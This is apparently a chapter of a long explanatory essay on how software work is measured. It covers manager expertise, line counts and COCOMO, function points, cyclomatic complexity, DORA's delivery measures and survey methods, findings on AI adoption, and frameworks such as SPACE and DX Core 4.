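
If a lack of expertise were the main problem, companies could put experts in charge, which might also make their staff happier. In a survey of 2,398 employees of two retail companies, supervisors' control was associated with low job satisfaction only when employees thought the supervisor was unfair or lacked expertise. Managers who don't know the work therefore have a reason to avoid telling people how to do it.

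*Boss Competence and Worker Well-being* (Artz, Goodall and Oswald, 2017) analyzes about 27,000 survey responses from American workers between 1979 and 1988. Workers who gave their supervisor the highest of four ratings for competence scored almost a full point higher on a four-point scale of job satisfaction than those who gave the lowest. Some of this difference could be temperament, because cheerful people may like both their job and their boss. So the researchers also followed people who stayed in the same job at the same workplace while their rating of the supervisor changed, and the difference shrank to a little over a third of a point. They acknowledge that supervisors were not assigned at random, so the results don't prove that competent bosses make workers more satisfied.

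They interpret competence as technical competence, but their British data suggest something broader. About 1,600 workers said whether their supervisor could do the worker's job and whether the supervisor knew their own job well. Taken alone, a supervisor's ability to do the worker's job was associated with about 0.4 points more satisfaction on a seven-point scale. When the calculation included both answers, that difference fell to less than 0.2 points, while a supervisor's knowledge of their own job, which consists largely of supervising, was associated with more than 0.8 points.

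Research at software companies has also found that people rate technical skill below most other qualities in a manager. Kalliamvakou, Bird and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes a Great Manager of Software Engineers?*, interviewed 37 people at Microsoft and then surveyed 563 engineers and managers about 15 qualities of a great manager. Being technical came 14th, with an average rating of 7.84 out of 10, and a positive working environment came first, with 9.05. When choosing between two candidates for a manager's job, 75% preferred the one with excellent social skills and adequate technical skills to the one with excellent technical skills and adequate social skills.

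Google reached a similar result with Project Oxygen, an internal study of more than 10,000 observations from sources such as performance reviews and staff surveys. According to ABA Journal's *Google Statisticians Study Performance Reviews for Good Manager Skills*, technical expertise came last among eight habits of good managers, although Google had been promoting people for it. Google's *Following the data* (2025) now lists ten behaviors, with technical skills eighth, but does not say whether the list is ranked.

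But evidence from these two companies tells us little about what happens when managers lack technical knowledge. Google had selected its managers for technical skill, so that skill would probably rank low among the things that separated its good managers from its average ones, even if they all needed it. Both candidates in the Microsoft question were also technically competent. People at Microsoft said that a technical manager would evaluate engineers' work more fairly, which is the ability that matters for the gap hypothesis. This evidence is consistent with a threshold effect, where managers need enough technical knowledge to follow the work but gain little from having more.

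### Companies full of experts measure too

Google and Microsoft measure a great deal, which suggests that metrics aren't only for people who can't read code. *Measuring Developer Productivity*, by Orosz and Noda, describes what 17 technology companies track, based on Noda's interviews with the teams responsible. Google has a specialized unit that measures how quickly and easily developers work and how good the results are. Microsoft uses its EngThrive dashboards and the SPACE measures, which its researchers helped create. Quartz's *Google is tackling the science of how to build excellent teams* reports that Google staff also rated their managers twice a year on the eight Project Oxygen attributes, and that managers could compare their scores with others'.

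Teams that measure developers also need numbers to defend their own budgets. Several smaller companies in Noda's group prefer "moveable" metrics, which a productivity team can visibly improve. GoodRx and Postman track the share of developers' time lost to obstacles, partly because it converts easily into money. The people measuring are experts themselves, but they still choose a figure that a finance chief will understand. For example, if a company pays its engineers $10 million a year and cuts lost time from 20% to 10%, the team can report a saving of $1 million.

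So people may measure software work heavily even when they understand it well. A lack of expertise could still affect how people use the numbers. Google's unit compares computer logs with diaries, interviews and developers' own sense of their speed. LinkedIn combines several metrics into a single score for its teams, but tells them never to use it as a target and reserves the right to change the formula. People need some knowledge of the work to see why such precautions are necessary.

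Expertise doesn't guarantee them, though. Uber has a dashboard that counts each engineer's proposed changes, and Orosz heard that some of its managers and directors had set monthly targets for that count. The group of 17 is also far from a random sample, because Noda approached well-known companies about their teams for this purpose. He runs DX, which sells such measurements, and Orosz has invested in it. Without a similar list for companies run by non-engineers, we can't tell whether expert-led companies measure more, less or about the same.

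### From the team to the boardroom

Each explanation seems to fit some levels of an organization better than others, although no study has compared them all in one set of software companies. Developers and team leads know the work and, like Beck, may measure some of it for their own benefit. Most of the other numbers they collect are probably for someone above them, so accountability is the best explanation at this level. The numbers they send also depend partly on which data is easy to collect.

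Many directors and department heads used to program, but they are responsible for more code than they could read, so they need figures they can add up and compare. Beck saw this at Facebook, where he worked for seven years. The company began by surveying developers about how they felt. People then computed an overall score to follow trends. Later, a manager's score became the average of their staff's scores, and a director's score became the average of their managers' scores. By the end, managers were offering good performance reviews in return for high scores. Facebook had plenty of people who understood software, but the averages still made sense to somebody at each step.

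The expertise gap applies best to chief executives and finance chiefs, who decide how much money engineering gets, often can't follow engineers' explanations, and are used to clear figures from sales. The direct evidence for this explanation is mostly testimony from people like Beck and Orosz. The explanations based on accountability and size are supported by systematic studies, though these are about fifty years old and at least partly about shops. Executives also have to answer to a board, so if they learned to program, they would probably ask different questions about the figures but still need them.

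Board members, investors and outside clients usually can't read the code either, and they also want numbers because the people who report to them benefit from good news. Porter's explanation is the most useful for these groups. It implies that a client who learned to read code would still want some figures from a supplier with a record of late deliveries. Most team leads can already read the code, so a company that wants them to rely less on counts of closed tasks should probably start by changing what its executives ask for.

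## Measuring the code: lines, function points and complexity

Many of the metrics managers ask for describe the code itself, and the oldest is the number of lines. *Beware of Counting LOC*, in Communications of the ACM, calls this by far the most common measure of a program's size. A line count is also about as easy to understand as a metric can be.

### What counts as a line

The short fix for the online shop's double charge might contain these instructions, which stop if the customer has already paid and otherwise charge the card:

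```
if (order.paid) {
    return;
}
charge(card);
```

Counting physical lines, meaning lines of text, gives four. The programmer could also put everything on one line, which would change the count but not what the program does. Counting logical lines, meaning instructions, gives three in either version: the check, the stop and the charge. Whoever counts also has to decide how to treat comments, blank lines, copied code and tool-generated code.

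The consultant Capers Jones (2014) reports in *The Mess of Software Metrics* that physical and logical counts of lines of code can differ by more than 500%, and that published work is split about evenly between the two. Two companies that both report lines per month may therefore be counting different things.

Line counts have survived anyway. In the days of punched cards, one card usually held one line, so a manager could see a program's size from its stack of cards. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) say the measure lasted because it was easy to collect and because a program's size tracks the effort of writing it closely enough to support cost models.

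### Predicting cost from size

Barry Boehm of the aerospace company TRW built the best known of these models, COCOMO (the Constructive Cost Model), from data on 63 projects. Its basic version predicts the effort for a simple project from size alone:

effort = 2.4 × KLOC^1.05

Effort is in person-months, one person-month being a month's work by one person, and KLOC is thousands of lines of code. For 10,000 lines, 10^1.05 is about 11.2, so the project should take about 27 person-months. For 100,000 lines, 100^1.05 is about 126, which gives about 302 person-months. Ten times as much code takes a little over eleven times as much work, because the exponent is slightly above 1. (The second figure is only an illustration. Boehm's simple projects usually had no more than 50,000 lines.)

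The estimate also depends on the kind of project. For software that has to work within tight constraints, such as a control system inside a larger machine, the formula is 3.6 × KLOC^1.20, so the same 10,000 lines would take about 57 person-months.

These estimates are rough. According to Sullivan and Darabond (1986), in *A decision support system for planning, control and auditing of DOD software*, the basic model came within a factor of two of the actual effort only 60% of the time, even on the projects Boehm had used to build it. At that accuracy, a project estimated at 27 person-months has a 40% chance of falling outside the range of about 13 to 54. Derek Jones also reports on his blog, Shape of Code, that he got a very different equation for simple projects using Boehm's own data.

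A fuller version of the model multiplies the estimate by 15 ratings of factors such as the programmers' skill and how reliable the software has to be. Boehm's *Software Engineering Economics* reports that this version came within 20% of the actual effort about 68% of the time, which is accurate enough to be useful in planning a budget.

Other companies could not use the formula without adjusting it, though. In *An Empirical Validation of Software Cost Estimation Models*, Kemerer (1986) tested four models, including COCOMO, on 15 finished projects at a consulting firm. The models' average errors ranged from 85% to 772% of the actual effort. An estimate can be at most 100% too low, so errors of several hundred percent must come from large overestimates. After Kemerer adjusted the models to the firm's own projects, the best one explained 88% of the variation in effort.

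Even that result makes the models that use lines of code look more accurate than they would be in practice, because Kemerer could count the lines after the projects had ended. A manager who needs a budget has to guess the count before anyone has written the program, which Boehm considers the biggest difficulty in using such models. He cites an experiment in which seven teams wrote a program to the same specification, and their versions ranged from 1,514 to 4,606 lines. In another experiment, six teams solved the same mathematical task in 33 to 165 lines.

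### Why a predictor of cost is not a measure of value

All seven teams in the first experiment were asked for the same product, but COCOMO would estimate more than three times as much effort for the longest version, at 4,606 lines, as for the shortest. That may be a reasonable forecast of cost, because longer programs do take longer to write, but it would be a strange basis for deciding which team did the most for its customer.

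Suppose two suppliers build the same stock system for the online shop, one in 10,000 lines and the other in 20,000. COCOMO's basic formula estimates about 27 person-months for the shorter program and 56 for the longer. The shop gets nothing for the extra 29 person-months, and it may also pay more for maintenance. COCOMO estimates yearly maintenance effort by multiplying the original effort by the share of the code that changes in a year. If a tenth of the code changes, the estimate is 2.7 person-months a year for the shorter system and 5.6 for the longer one.

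Higher quality requirements can even lower measured output. In Boehm's fuller model, a project that needs high reliability takes 15% more effort than an ordinary one of the same size. Its developers therefore write about 13% fewer lines per month, and a manager looking only at that figure would think they had slowed down. *Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) lists lines of code over time among traditional measures that fail to capture quality and maintainability.

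### The paradox of the better language

Line counts are especially misleading when people compare programming languages. *Cross-language productivity comparisons* (Sommerville, 2008) gives the example of a control program that a programmer can write in assembly language, which spells out each step for the processor, or in C, where one line can replace several lines of assembly.

Analysis, design and documentation take 10 weeks whether the program is written in assembly language or C. Coding and testing take 18 weeks in assembly language and 10 in C. The assembly version has 5,000 lines and takes 28 weeks, or seven four-week months, which makes 714 lines a month. The C version has 1,500 lines and takes 20 weeks, which makes 300 lines a month. The C programmer therefore finishes eight weeks earlier but appears less than half as productive when measured by lines per month.

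Sommerville attributes the difference to a calculation that includes the time for all the work but counts only the code. Analysis and design take just as long for a short program, so that time is spread over fewer lines. Counting only the coding time narrows the difference but doesn't remove it, because a line of C does more than a line of assembly language. Coding takes eight weeks in assembly language and four in C, so the assembly programmer still writes 625 lines a week and the C programmer 375.

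Capers Jones (2012), in *Software Quality Metrics*, describes the same paradox on a larger scale, with figures for one telephone switching system in ten languages. Four of them are enough to show the pattern. (The line totals come from multiplying the effort by the lines per month.)

| Language | Effort in person-months | Approximate lines | Lines per person-month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly | 782 | 375,000 | 480 |
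| C | 461 | 191,000 | 414 |
| C++ | 294 | 83,000 | 281 |
| Smalltalk | 195 | 32,000 | 162 |

The Smalltalk version takes a quarter of the effort of the assembly version, yet its programmers appear to work at a third of the speed when measured by lines of code. A company is unlikely to have built the same switch ten times, at a total of about 300 person-years, so some of the figures are presumably estimates. Jones also runs a measurement business and has long argued for a rival metric. But the paradox doesn't depend on the exact figures, because it appears whenever a new language shortens the program by a larger percentage than it reduces the work.

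Jones reports that developers at a telecommunications company wanted to switch to newer languages such as Smalltalk, but managers resisted because the company's own line counts made the old languages look more productive. The developers knew enough to see what was wrong with the figures, but the managers had the authority to decide. This is one consultant's account of one client, but it is a good example of the harm an expertise gap can do.

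The number of defects per thousand lines has the same flaw. In another of Jones's examples, a program takes 2,000 lines in C and 1,000 in Java, a newer language. The C version has 65 defects, including mistakes in its requirements and design, and the Java version has 50. That is 32.5 defects per thousand lines for C and 50 for Java, so the version with fewer defects gets the worse score.

### Minus 2,000 lines

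Bill Atkinson made the best-known protest against line counts at Apple in early 1982. MacTrast's *Amazing Apple Anecdote* (2012) reproduces the account by Andy Hertzfeld, a programmer who worked with Atkinson.

The team behind Apple's Lisa computer hoped to ship its software within six months, and some managers decided to track each engineer's progress. Every Friday, engineers had to report on a form how many lines of code they had written that week. Atkinson, whom Hertzfeld considered by far the most important person on the project, thought this was silly. He wanted to make programs as small and fast as possible, and he believed that counting lines encouraged bloated code.

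When the first form arrived, Atkinson was finishing a rewrite of part of QuickDraw, the software that drew graphics on the screen. His new code for handling regions (areas of any shape) used a simpler and more general method, ran almost six times as fast and was about 2,000 lines shorter. He wrote −2000 in the space for lines of code.

Hertzfeld didn't know how the managers reacted, but after a couple more weeks they stopped asking Atkinson for the form. They may have seen his point or just decided not to argue with their best programmer. Hertzfeld doesn't say whether anyone else had to keep filling in the form.

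Atkinson's view of good code was the opposite of the one behind the weekly form. *MacPaint and QuickDraw Source Code* (Shustek, 2010) quotes him as saying that he rewrote whole sections to make them clearer, and that software needs at least five rewrites from scratch to become smooth. Most of that work would appear on the form as zero or negative lines of code.

QuickDraw also shows that a line count can indicate how much effort a program took. The version for the Macintosh, Apple's next computer, has 17,101 lines, and the simple COCOMO formula estimates about 47 person-months for that length. Atkinson told Steve Jobs that he had worked on it on and off for four years. The estimate is surprisingly close, given that a graphics library written in assembly language is hardly a typical simple project. But another 2,000 lines would have raised the estimate by about six person-months without making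 QuickDraw any better.

### Counting what the program does

Allan Albrecht of IBM proposed a different unit in 1979. A function point measures what a program does for its users, so the count should be the same in any programming language. In the form that became standard, the counter sorts the program's functions into five categories, multiplies the number in each category by a weight, and adds up the results. Here is a count for a small ordering system at the online shop, using the standard weights for functions of average difficulty:

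| Category | In the shop's system | Number | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Place an order, cancel an order, change an address | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Outputs | Invoice, monthly sales report | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Inquiries | Look up an order, check the stock | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Files the system maintains | Orders, customers | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Files other systems maintain | Postal codes | 1 | 7 | 7 |
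| **Total** | | | | **57** |

Padding the code or rewriting the system in a better language would not change the function-point total, so a team that finished sooner would show more points per month. This removes Jones's paradox. Jones puts the telephone switch at 1,500 function points in every language, which comes to 1.9 points per person-month in assembly language and 7.7 in Smalltalk.

Another advantage is that people can count function points from a specification, before any code exists. Kemerer's study also supported Albrecht's method of predicting effort from function points, for which nearly all the earlier evidence had come from IBM. After adjustment, however, COCOMO and another model based on lines of code fitted the firm's projects better than the two models that didn't use line counts. They probably fitted better partly because the study had exact line counts from finished projects.

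Function points also leave out a great deal. Fitzpatrick (1997) warns that they work poorly for individual files or routines. Neither fix for the double charge adds a function, so both score zero under the standard rules. The ordering system would still score 57 points if its code were tangled and it kept card details in a forgotten file.

The count also depends on judgment. If a second counter treats the shop's customers and their delivery addresses as two separate files, the total rises from 57 to 67, or by 18%, although the system hasn't changed. Trained counters usually differ by less. In a field experiment Kemerer published in 1993, pairs of counters who applied the standard rules to the same system differed by a little over 10% on average.

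Counts made under different rules are harder to compare. Jones lists four versions of function points that produce different counts, even though each has an international standard. Supporters of each version claim that theirs is accurate, but a program has no true number of function points, and Jones points out that there is no independent way to check these claims.

Careful counting also takes time, so some people count lines of code instead and convert them to function points, for example by assuming about 107 COBOL statements per function point. Jones calls this very inaccurate, because conversion rates vary by more than 500% between languages and companies, but thinks that as many as 100,000 projects may have used it. An executive who receives such a figure can't tell that it is a converted line count without knowing how the team produced it.

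### Paying by the function point

Function points appeal to buyers because they measure what the buyer gets. A government agency that pays a supplier by the hour pays more for slow work, and usually can't judge whether the hours were necessary. If it pays by the function point, the supplier bears the cost of working slowly.

Brazil's federal government has used this approach on a large scale. The federal audit court requires agencies to tie payment for IT services to results or service levels, and accepts hourly payment only as a justified exception. Function points gave agencies a result they could count. The government also published its own counting guide, because the standard rules barely cover work that adds no functions, such as fixing bugs or changing the look of a screen.

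At a price of 1,000 reais per point, the shop's ordering system would cost 57,000 reais by the first count and 67,000 by the second. A disagreement that hardly matters in a forecast would then change the price by 10,000 reais. An agency still needs its own trained counters to check the supplier's total, but counting inputs and files is easier to learn than programming, and people can do it without knowing how to program.

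This helps a buyer who knows less about software than the supplier. In the terms used for credence goods, the buyer can now verify how much the supplier delivered, but still not whether the code is good. A supplier paid a fixed price for each function saves money by writing it carelessly.

### Counting the paths through the code

Thomas McCabe tried to measure the code's structure rather than its size. His cyclomatic complexity, introduced in 1976, treats a program as a diagram in which each step is a node and each possible move from one step to another is an edge. For a single routine, the formula is:

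complexity = edges − nodes + 2

Suppose the short fix for the double charge works like this:

1. Is the order already paid? If so, go to step 5. If not, go to step 2.
2. Charge the card, then go to step 3.
3. Did the charge succeed? If so, go to step 5. If not, go to step 4.
4. Show an error, then go to step 6.
5. Show the receipt, then go to step 6.
6. Finish.

There are six nodes. Steps 1 and 3 each have two ways out, steps 2, 4 and 5 have one, and step 6 has none, which makes seven edges. The complexity is 7 − 6 + 2 = 3. For a routine like this, the complexity equals the number of yes-or-no decisions plus one. It is also the minimum number of separate paths a tester should try. Here those paths are an order the customer has already paid for, a charge that succeeds and a charge that fails.

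If the long fix repeats both decisions for each of its three card types and needs two more to tell the types apart, it has eight decisions and a complexity of 9. The short fix scores better on McCabe's measure, whereas a count of closed bugs or passed tests couldn't distinguish the two. But 9 is within the limit of 10 that McCabe suggested for a routine, so a tool that flagged only scores above 10 would accept the long fix. Writing the card details to a temporary file adds no decisions, so it doesn't affect the score.

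Longer programs tend to contain more decisions, so a high complexity score may reflect little more than length. Boehm reviewed the early research on McCabe's measure and on the formulas of Maurice Halstead, who counted the operators in a program and the values they act on. He found that these measures correlated reasonably well with development effort, but no better than a plain count of lines. Derek Jones has reached a similar conclusion about other characteristics of software, and suspects that people like fancy formulas because they feel more sophisticated.

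To be worth collecting, a complexity score has to add something once we know the size. Suppose that complexity and length have a correlation of 0.9, and that each has a correlation of 0.6 with the number of bugs. Complexity looks like a fairly good predictor of bugs. But among routines of the same length, its correlation with bugs would be:

(0.6 − 0.9 × 0.6) / √((1 − 0.9²) × (1 − 0.6²)) ≈ 0.17

Squaring this gives 0.03, so complexity would explain only about 3% of the variation in bugs that length leaves unexplained.

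Complexity may overlap less with size than the early studies suggested. Landman, Serebrenik and Vinju compared complexity with length in 17.6 million Java methods and 6.3 million C functions. They found only a moderate correlation, which became stronger when they added up the figures for larger units of code. A total for a whole system is therefore likely to be little more than a measure of size, though it is the kind of figure that ends up in an executive's report. The score for a single method or function can still point a reviewer to code with an unusual number of branches, and Boehm also thought that some of these measures had been useful for finding error-prone parts of a program.

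### Do the metrics agree with experts?

A metric could still help people who can't read code if it roughly matched a good programmer's judgment. Scalabrino and colleagues tested this for one part of code quality in *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*. They collected 444 evaluations from 63 developers, who looked at pieces of Java code, reported whether they understood them and answered questions to show it. They compared the results with 121 metrics describing the code, its documentation and the developers themselves, including measures of size, complexity and readability.

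None of the 121 metrics captured how understandable the code was. Combining them helped somewhat, but not enough for practical use. This is a serious problem for dashboards that present a complexity score as a measure of how easily developers can work with the code.

But experts also disagree with one another, which limits how closely any metric can match their judgments. Suppose two reviewers each sort code correctly into "easy to maintain" and "hard to maintain" 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree on only 68% of the code (0.8² + 0.2²). Even a perfect metric would disagree with each reviewer about 20% of the code, and anyone who trusted that reviewer would count those disagreements as the metric's errors.

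In 2020, Schnappinger and colleagues asked 70 professionals to rate the maintainability of code from nine Java projects, and found significant disagreement in 17% of cases. They then combined the ratings into a consensus for more than 500 classes, the units that make up a Java program. In later work, members of the group trained a model to predict that consensus from static metrics, which a tool can calculate without running the code, and the model did about as well as a human expert.

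That result is more encouraging than Scalabrino's, but the two are compatible. Scalabrino's team tried to predict whether a particular developer would understand a short piece of code, and that depends a lot on the developer. A consensus averages out differences between developers. Whole classes also vary more in size and structure than short pieces of code, so they are easier to tell apart using metrics.

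A manager who lacks the expertise to judge code could probably learn more from such a model than from a line count or a complexity score. But the model depends on ratings that dozens of professionals gave to code written by people. A company that wanted to use it on a coding agent's output would need experts to rate a sample of that output too, because an agent may write code that scores well on every static measure but is still hard to change.

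## Measuring delivery: the DORA measures and their successors

Managers can also measure how changes to the code reach users, regardless of what the code contains. The best-known measures of this kind come from DORA, a research program that began as DevOps Research and Assessment and has belonged to Google Cloud since 2018. (DevOps is the practice of having the people who write software work closely with the people who run it.) DORA started with four measures and now has five.

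### The five measures

All five describe deployments. To deploy a change is to put it into production, the live system that customers use. Before that, a developer commits the change, which means recording it in version control, the system that keeps the code's history. DORA's current definitions, as given by Harvey, in *DORA’s software delivery performance metrics*, are roughly these:

- change lead time: the time from committing a change to deploying it
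- deployment frequency: the number of deployments in a given period, or the time between them
- failed deployment recovery time: how long it takes to recover from a deployment that needs immediate intervention
- change fail rate: the share of deployments that need immediate intervention
- deployment rework rate: the share of deployments that nobody planned and that an incident in production made necessary

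DORA groups lead time, deployment frequency and recovery time under "throughput", and the two rates under "instability".

DORA has changed these definitions over time. *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (Harvey, 2026) reports that DORA's first study, in 2014, left the change fail rate out of its definition of performance because the rate didn't vary closely enough with the other measures to count as part of the same underlying quality. Until 2023, recovery time also covered failures that no software change had caused, such as an outage at a data center. A company that compares its recovery time in 2022 with this year's may therefore be comparing two different measures. In 2024, DORA added the rework rate to test its idea that the change fail rate was a proxy for how much work teams had to redo.

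DORA also has a new name for this group, "instability" instead of "stability". Fenton (2025), in *The DORA 4 key metrics become 5*, explains that poor results are a sign of instability but good results don't prove stability, just as a normal temperature doesn't prove that someone is healthy.

### Two months at the online shop

Suppose the online shop's team made 12 deployments in May, each containing one change, over 20 working days. Nine were planned, and their changes waited 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 9 days between commit and deployment. Two of the planned changes broke something. The team deployed an unplanned fix for each, recovering from one failure in two hours and from the other in six. A third unplanned deployment fixed the double charge, an old bug that customers had complained about. The team deployed each of the three fixes within an hour of committing it.

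In June the team does the same amount of work and has the same problems, but it changes some habits. It splits each planned change into three parts and deploys them separately, making 27 planned deployments in addition to three unplanned ones. Developers keep their work on their own computers and commit it on the day they deploy it. The team also starts measuring recovery time when somebody opens an incident report, an hour after the problem begins.

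| Measure | Calculation for May | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment frequency | 12 deployments in four weeks | 3 a week | 7.5 a week |
| Change lead time | Median of 12 changes | 3 days | Less than a day |
| Recovery time | Average of 2 and 6 hours | 4 hours | 3 hours |
| Change fail rate | 2 of 12 deployments | 17% | 7% |
| Rework rate | 3 of 12 deployments | 25% | 10% |

All five numbers improve, although customers get the same features on the same days and run into the same number of problems. The team would also rank higher in an industry comparison. About 62% of respondents to the survey for DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) reported a change fail rate below 16%, so May's rate looks poor. June's rate would put the team in the best 36%.

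DORA recommends splitting changes because small changes are easier to understand and easier to recover from when they fail. But if splitting had made the shop's software safer, the number of failures would have dropped too. There are still two, and the failure rate falls only because the team divides them by 30 instead of 12. A manager can catch this by looking at the number of failures as well as the rate.

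None of the five figures depends on how the team fixed the double charge. The 17-line fix and the 300-line fix each count as one unplanned deployment.

### Records anyone can read

Nobody has to read code to calculate these measures. The times come from version control and deployment records, and the failures from incident reports. A finance chief can follow a sentence like "We release three times a week, and one release in six causes trouble." *DORA 2025* (Harvey, 2025), DORA's review of the year, reports that DORA made 267 changes to its own website, more than one per working day. Anyone can understand that figure, though it doesn't show whether the website got better.

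Delivery measures have become popular with boards. Harvey took coverage in the Financial Times as confirmation that boards now care about software delivery, and Circei (2026), in *DORA Is Pausing the Survey*, writes that every vice president of engineering has had to answer questions about DORA's measures in a board meeting. (Circei runs Waydev, a company that sells such measurements.)

Insiders still have to decide, for example, whether a slow checkout page needs "immediate intervention" or can wait until Monday, and that decision changes the fail rate. DORA also notes that a team may deploy rarely because of technical debt, bureaucracy or burnout, and that the measures don't show which.

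DORA gives an example of how a team should use the DORA measures. Developers notice that their lead time is growing, look through their records and find that code reviews are taking longer. They agree to make smaller changes and review them sooner, and they check the figures again a month later. This works because the developers reading the figures understand the work being measured.

Harvey advises measuring one application at a time and warns that blending figures from several teams or comparing very different applications, such as a mobile app and a mainframe system, can be a problem. The DORA measures are easy for non-experts to read, but an executive with 40 teams wants them as a total or a ranking, which DORA advises against.

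### The surveys behind the measures

DORA's evidence comes mostly from surveys. The measures became famous through *Accelerate* (2018), a book by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim. *Accelerate* drew on more than 23,000 survey responses from over 2,000 organizations, and reported that high performers in software delivery were twice as likely as low performers to exceed their organizations' goals for profitability, market share and productivity.

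DORA collected nearly 5,000 survey responses in June and July 2025 and interviewed 78 people. It recruited respondents through blog posts, emails and social media, asked them to share the survey, and used a panel to reach groups and industries it would otherwise have missed. People who volunteer for a survey on software delivery probably care more about the subject than most, so the "best 36%" above is the best 36% of respondents, not of the industry.

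Respondents estimated their own figures and chose from broad ranges, such as "between one week and one month". DORA wants people to measure a single application, but its deployment frequency question asked how often "your organization" deploys code. This wording adds some noise, because somebody at a bank with 200 applications could reasonably have answered for one of them or for all of them.

DORA used cluster analysis to find types of team. This method groups respondents with similar scores, and researchers then name each group. In 2025 they used eight scores, including throughput, instability, product performance and burnout, and found seven groups.

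Two of the groups, together about 40% of respondents, did well on both throughput and stability. This shows that teams can have both, but DORA goes further and takes it as strong evidence that the trade-off between speed and stability is a myth. A team with good tools and plenty of staff may be fast and stable for those reasons, while another team told to double its releases still causes more failures.

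Other groups show how little delivery figures may reveal about the product:

- "Stable and methodical" teams (15% of respondents) did valuable, high-quality work at a slow pace.
- "High impact, low cadence" teams (7%) had strong products but low throughput and high instability.
- Teams "constrained by process" (17%) ran stable systems and produced little value for customers.

(Oddly, DORA uses the "low cadence" teams as a warning against speed without stability, although by its own description they are slow.)

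The link to organizational performance is harder to assess, because the same person rates both the company's success and the team's delivery. A developer who is happy at work may rate both favorably, which would create a correlation even if the two were unrelated. Profitable companies can also afford better deployment tools, so success may lead to fast delivery rather than result from it.

DORA addresses some of these problems. Its researchers diagram the causal relationships they think exist, then compare people who are alike in the factors that might otherwise skew the comparison. In a simplified example, they adjust for experience, resources and how stable the organization's priorities are. Since 2025 they have preferred the term "comparisons" to "effects", because they don't want to give "false assurances" that they understand the causes. But they explain this in an endnote, while the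 executive summary, which executives are more likely to read, states that AI "improves" throughput and that seven practices are "proven" to strengthen its benefits.

DORA responds to the complaint that survey respondents misremember or flatter themselves by arguing that computer logs aren't objective either. Companies record events differently, systems make errors, and people interpret the results with their own biases. DORA adds that surveys can capture things logs can't, such as satisfaction. These are fair reasons to use surveys, but they don't show that respondents' estimates of their own lead times match their companies' records.

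### Performance instead of productivity

DORA also advises managers who want to know how productive their developers are to measure something other than productivity. Fenton and colleagues write that a toaster factory that uses more materials makes more toasters, but a company that writes more code may not earn more money.

They recommend measuring performance, meaning how well a team can change and update an application over time. Performance can't be an individual score, since a developer may commit few changes only because colleagues are slow to review them. A manager should look for causes like that before blaming the person.

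The advice rules out the crudest uses of the numbers but doesn't remove the problem entirely. Deployment frequency is still a count of output, and a team can deploy twice a day for a year without building anything customers want. That is presumably why Fenton and colleagues tell executives to measure software against its purpose and leave the delivery measures mainly to teams and their managers. Harvey also warns against turning the measures into goals. An order that every application must deploy several times a day by the end of the year makes teams more likely to do what the online shop did in June.

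### What DORA found about AI

In 2024, DORA estimated that throughput was 1.5% lower and instability 7.2% higher for every 25% increase in AI adoption. The result was awkward for supporters of AI. Gene Kim, who helped start the research, called it the "DORA 2024 anomaly" in the foreword to the next report.

By 2025, 90% of respondents used AI at work. (The executive summary gives 95%, but the chapter on adoption and its chart both give 90%.) Higher adoption was now associated with higher throughput, better product performance and more time on valuable work, but still with higher instability. It made no measurable difference to burnout or friction.

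We can't tell from these figures how much AI's relationship with throughput improved, because DORA changed its units. The 2024 estimates were percentages. The 2025 estimates are standardized, so each gives the number of standard deviations by which an outcome differs when AI adoption is one standard deviation higher. All ten were roughly 0.2 or less. If people's heights have a standard deviation of 7 centimeters, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations is 1.4 centimeters, which would be hard to notice in any one person.

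DORA tested whether instability did less harm where AI adoption was higher, and found no evidence that it did. Some people argue that instability matters less when a team can fix problems quickly with AI, but it was still associated with worse products and more burnout. Harvey told TechTarget it was not surprising that throughput improved first, since there is always pressure to move faster and stability comes second.

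DORA's measure of AI adoption also complicates the results. It combines how much people rely on AI, how often they turn to it when they have a problem, and how much they trust what it produces. Someone who trusts AI's output gets a higher adoption score and will probably also think better of the code AI helped write. The positive link between adoption and code quality may be partly due to this.

The survey is also weak evidence about coding agents. In mid-2025, 61% of respondents had never let an AI work in the background and change code without direct oversight, so most of the results concern chatbots and tools that suggest the next line. DORA said its measures may no longer be enough and may need to change for work with AI.

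There is no 2026 survey to settle the matter. According to Circei, DORA announced around the start of September that it would not run one or publish an annual report this year, and that it wanted to rely more on interviews and observation. DORA had already published *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), which InfoQ's *New DORA Report Claims Strong Engineering Foundations Drive AI Return on Investment* (2026) describes as a framework for turning engineering metrics into financial returns. A board can understand a dollar estimate even more easily than a lead time, but the estimate is further removed from the code.

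Circei thinks the decision was mostly right, because a yearly survey goes out of date soon after publication and developers' impressions of AI are unreliable. DORA's 2025 report cites an experiment by the research group METR in which developers took 19% longer with early-2025 AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Circei regrets losing a benchmark from a party with nothing to sell. This description is a little generous, since Google sells cloud services and AI coding tools, but most of the alternatives come from companies whose main business is selling measurement.

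### SPACE, DX Core 4 and EngThrive

DORA's measures leave out the developers themselves, so they can miss problems such as burnout. At Microsoft, pull requests per developer rose by more than 20% in the first two months of compulsory remote work in early 2020, and the company's share price rose by more than 15%. Houck and colleagues write that 78% of developers reported feeling burned out during the same period. They don't give a figure for the months before, so we can't tell how much of the burnout was new. But an executive who saw only the pull requests would have thought everything was going well.

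SPACE deals with this by naming five dimensions of productivity: satisfaction, performance, activity, communication and efficiency. It recommends covering at least three of them and including at least one measure of how developers see their own work. It also expects well-chosen metrics to be in tension, so that improving one can worsen another. A team that counts pull requests might therefore also ask developers whether they have enough uninterrupted time. SPACE doesn't prescribe a fixed list of metrics, so two companies can both follow it and have no metrics in common.

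DX Core 4 is closer to a finished product. DX says engineering leaders kept asking which framework to use, so it combined DORA, SPACE and a framework for developers' experience into four dimensions: speed, effectiveness, quality and business impact. The main measure of speed is pull requests per engineer, and the main measure of quality is DORA's change fail rate. DX says more than 300 companies have used the framework and reports results such as efficiency gains of 3% to 12%, but it gives no comparison with similar companies that didn't use it. Circei, a competitor, objects that DX owns the index used to measure developers' experience, so customers who leave DX can't take that measure with them.

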